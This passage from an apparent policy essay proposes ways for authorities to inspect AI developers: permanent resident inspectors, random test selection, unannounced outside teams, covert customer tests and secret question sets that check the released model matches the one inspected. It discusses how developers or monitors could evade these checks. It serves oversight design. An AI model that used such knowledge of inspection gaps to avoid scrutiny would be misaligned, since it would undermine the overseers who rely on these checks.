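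Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell an evaluator informally things they would never put in a formal document, including concerns they have kept from their managers. Anthropic encourages employees to talk, which makes this more likely. OpenAI's terms make it less likely, because Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest candidates. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer's remark may still lead Apollo to the relevant log, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

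A developer may also, for good security reasons, log everything its residents open on a company laptop. If the team under inspection can read that log, it can see which system the residents are studying and tidy it up within a day. The EU's rules partly address this by letting the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that could track the Commission's access. A less drastic solution is to keep the logs with a security team that has no part in the work under inspection.

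Live tests inside a company can also have the Volkswagen problem. Evaluators who attack a working monitor may set off false alarms, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer could tag the evaluators' traffic and filter the resulting alerts. But a monitor or a night shift that can see the tag might treat the test differently from a real attack. If the test is meant to measure how staff respond, only one or two people should be able to see the tag, and they should be ready to stop the test if it disrupts real work.

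Permanent inspectors therefore need surprise as much as visiting ones do, but they can achieve it much more easily because they have already passed vetting and received their laptops. They can choose a system by lot in the morning and test it before lunch without announcing the choice, so staff know they are in the building but not what they will examine next.

None of this helps if the company can end the arrangement. So far, developers decide whom to invite, which questions evaluators may examine and whether they can return. A company with something serious to hide could let a six-week pilot expire and blame the workload. An authority doesn't need the developer's consent for a covert customer test or an unannounced inspection. But customer tests can't examine training or internal use, and in the EU unannounced inspections cover only AI systems such as chatbots.

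### Combining the methods

Since each method fails in a different way, an authority would do best to use several of them.

| Method | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | Knowledge of the systems, direct tests, follow-up on repairs | What staff keep from them, and faults they have got used to |
| Random choice of what residents test | No time to prepare the item tested | Systems missing from the list |
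| Unannounced visits by another team | A check on the residents as well as the company | Faults that take weeks to understand |
| Covert customer tests | The product as customers receive it | Training and internal use |
| Records held by outsiders | Events that the developer didn't record | Work done entirely on the developer's own machines |
| Tips from staff | Where to look | What nobody has noticed or dares to report |

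Resident inspectors and live tests can together check whether the public model is the version that passed inspection, which neither could do alone. Before a release, the residents could record how the tested version answers a few hundred secret questions. Officials with ordinary accounts could then put the same questions to the public service, mixed in with everyday requests. If the answers no longer match, the developer may have released a different version from the one that passed, or it may have updated the model legitimately. The residents could check for a legitimate update the same day.

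An outside team could arrive unannounced every few months and repeat one of the permanent inspectors' tests. A different result would suggest that the system had changed, or that the inspectors had made a mistake or become too lenient. A matching result would protect honest inspectors from the suspicion that the company had captured them.

In the EU, the AI Office can already run covert tests and make unannounced visits for products such as ChatGPT, but it has no right to keep inspectors at a developer permanently. Voluntary evaluators could fill that gap only if their findings reached the office. Evaluators usually give the developer their full private findings, so the office could probably obtain an unredacted copy through a request for information, but developers might then invite fewer evaluators or show them less. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take particularly serious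 concerns to a government body if the company and its board fail to deal with them. A contract that guaranteed this would be better than relying on a later request for information.

Adding a second team is worthwhile only if it makes different mistakes. If resident inspectors miss 40 percent of deviations and an outside team misses 60 percent, the two together miss 24 percent, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But if both work from the developer's list of systems, neither will test a system that isn't on it. In the worst case, the outside team finds only what the residents already found, and the two together still miss 40 percent. The outside team should therefore draw up its own list, for example from the electricity and cloud computing bills, before it asks the developer for anything.
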